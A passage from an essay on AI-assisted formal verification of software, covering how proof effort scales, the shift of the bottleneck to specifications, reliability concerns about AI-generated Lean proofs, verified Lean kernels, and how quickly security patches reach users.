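The essay's other assumption, that effort grows with the square of length, could still be right. Anthropic's project covered many small programs, and the effort of proving separate programs correct grows only in proportion to their number. The formula gives 2,000 person-years without AI for a hundred programs of 10,000 lines each, but 200,000 for a single program of a million lines. Success with 123 libraries therefore doesn't show that anyone could soon prove a whole browser correct. It does strengthen the case for dividing large products into small, isolated parts, as Buterin and Gligor et al. recommend.

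OpenNET reports that Anthropic's proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design much less common than the x86 design in most PCs and servers. The same library compiled for x86 is a different set of instructions and needs its own proof. In October 2026 Leip announced what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover a complete x86 program running on Linux from start to finish, so this gap may close soon.

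### Cheap proofs and good specifications

Making proofs easier to produce would help most with the incidents in the low estimate, because tools can generate the specifications for generic proofs. To get from 5% towards 24%, people have to specify what each product should not allow, and a faster prover doesn't supply that knowledge. Tolmach and Klaus write that the bottleneck has already moved from constructing proofs to specifying and modelling the system.

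People may also examine specifications less carefully as proofs become common. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of supposedly verified software a thousandfold. When each proof took years, other experts reviewed it and the researchers' reputations depended on having proved something worthwhile, but neither safeguard works well at the new scale.

Mathematicians have the same problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with code for the proof checker Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that AI-generated Lean code needs further tests before anyone can rely on it, and that in many cases nobody had run them systematically. A theorem is usually easier to state than the security requirements of an office program, so software is likely to need more checking.

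The risk of a faulty proof checker is falling much faster. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional checkers that now come with Lean. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close supervision by an expert. The proof rules out mistakes in con-leche's code that would let it accept a contradiction, but a compiler error could still make it accept one, so the developers also made a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler. Con-leche can check Lean's entire mathematical library in about 100 seconds, so running a second check adds little time.

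### Getting proved code to users

A proof protects only the people who install the proved program. Mozilla predicted that defenders could win decisively. Schneier agreed, writing in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* that AI bug-finding favours defenders if they can fix the flaws and "push those patches out to users quickly".

Browser makers can usually do this, because browsers update themselves. Large organisations are slower because they have to test each update first, since it might break something important. Schneier suggests that AI could speed this up by writing more reliable patches and testing them on a simulated copy of the organisation's systems. If it doesn't, attackers will still have time to exploit each flaw before the update arrives.

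Sometimes even immediate patching would be too late. KnowBe4's *Voice Phishing is a Growing Social Engineering Threat* cites a Mandiant estimate that the average time to exploitation has fallen to minus seven days, so attackers begin, on average, a week before the patch exists. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could account for much of that average, so it may not describe a typical flaw. The estimate still supports Galois's case for proving code correct before release.

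Organisations that are slow to patch would probably also be slow to replace their existing software with proved versions. Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on old software that defenders can't reliably fix, so these organisations could face more attacks as everyone else becomes better protected.
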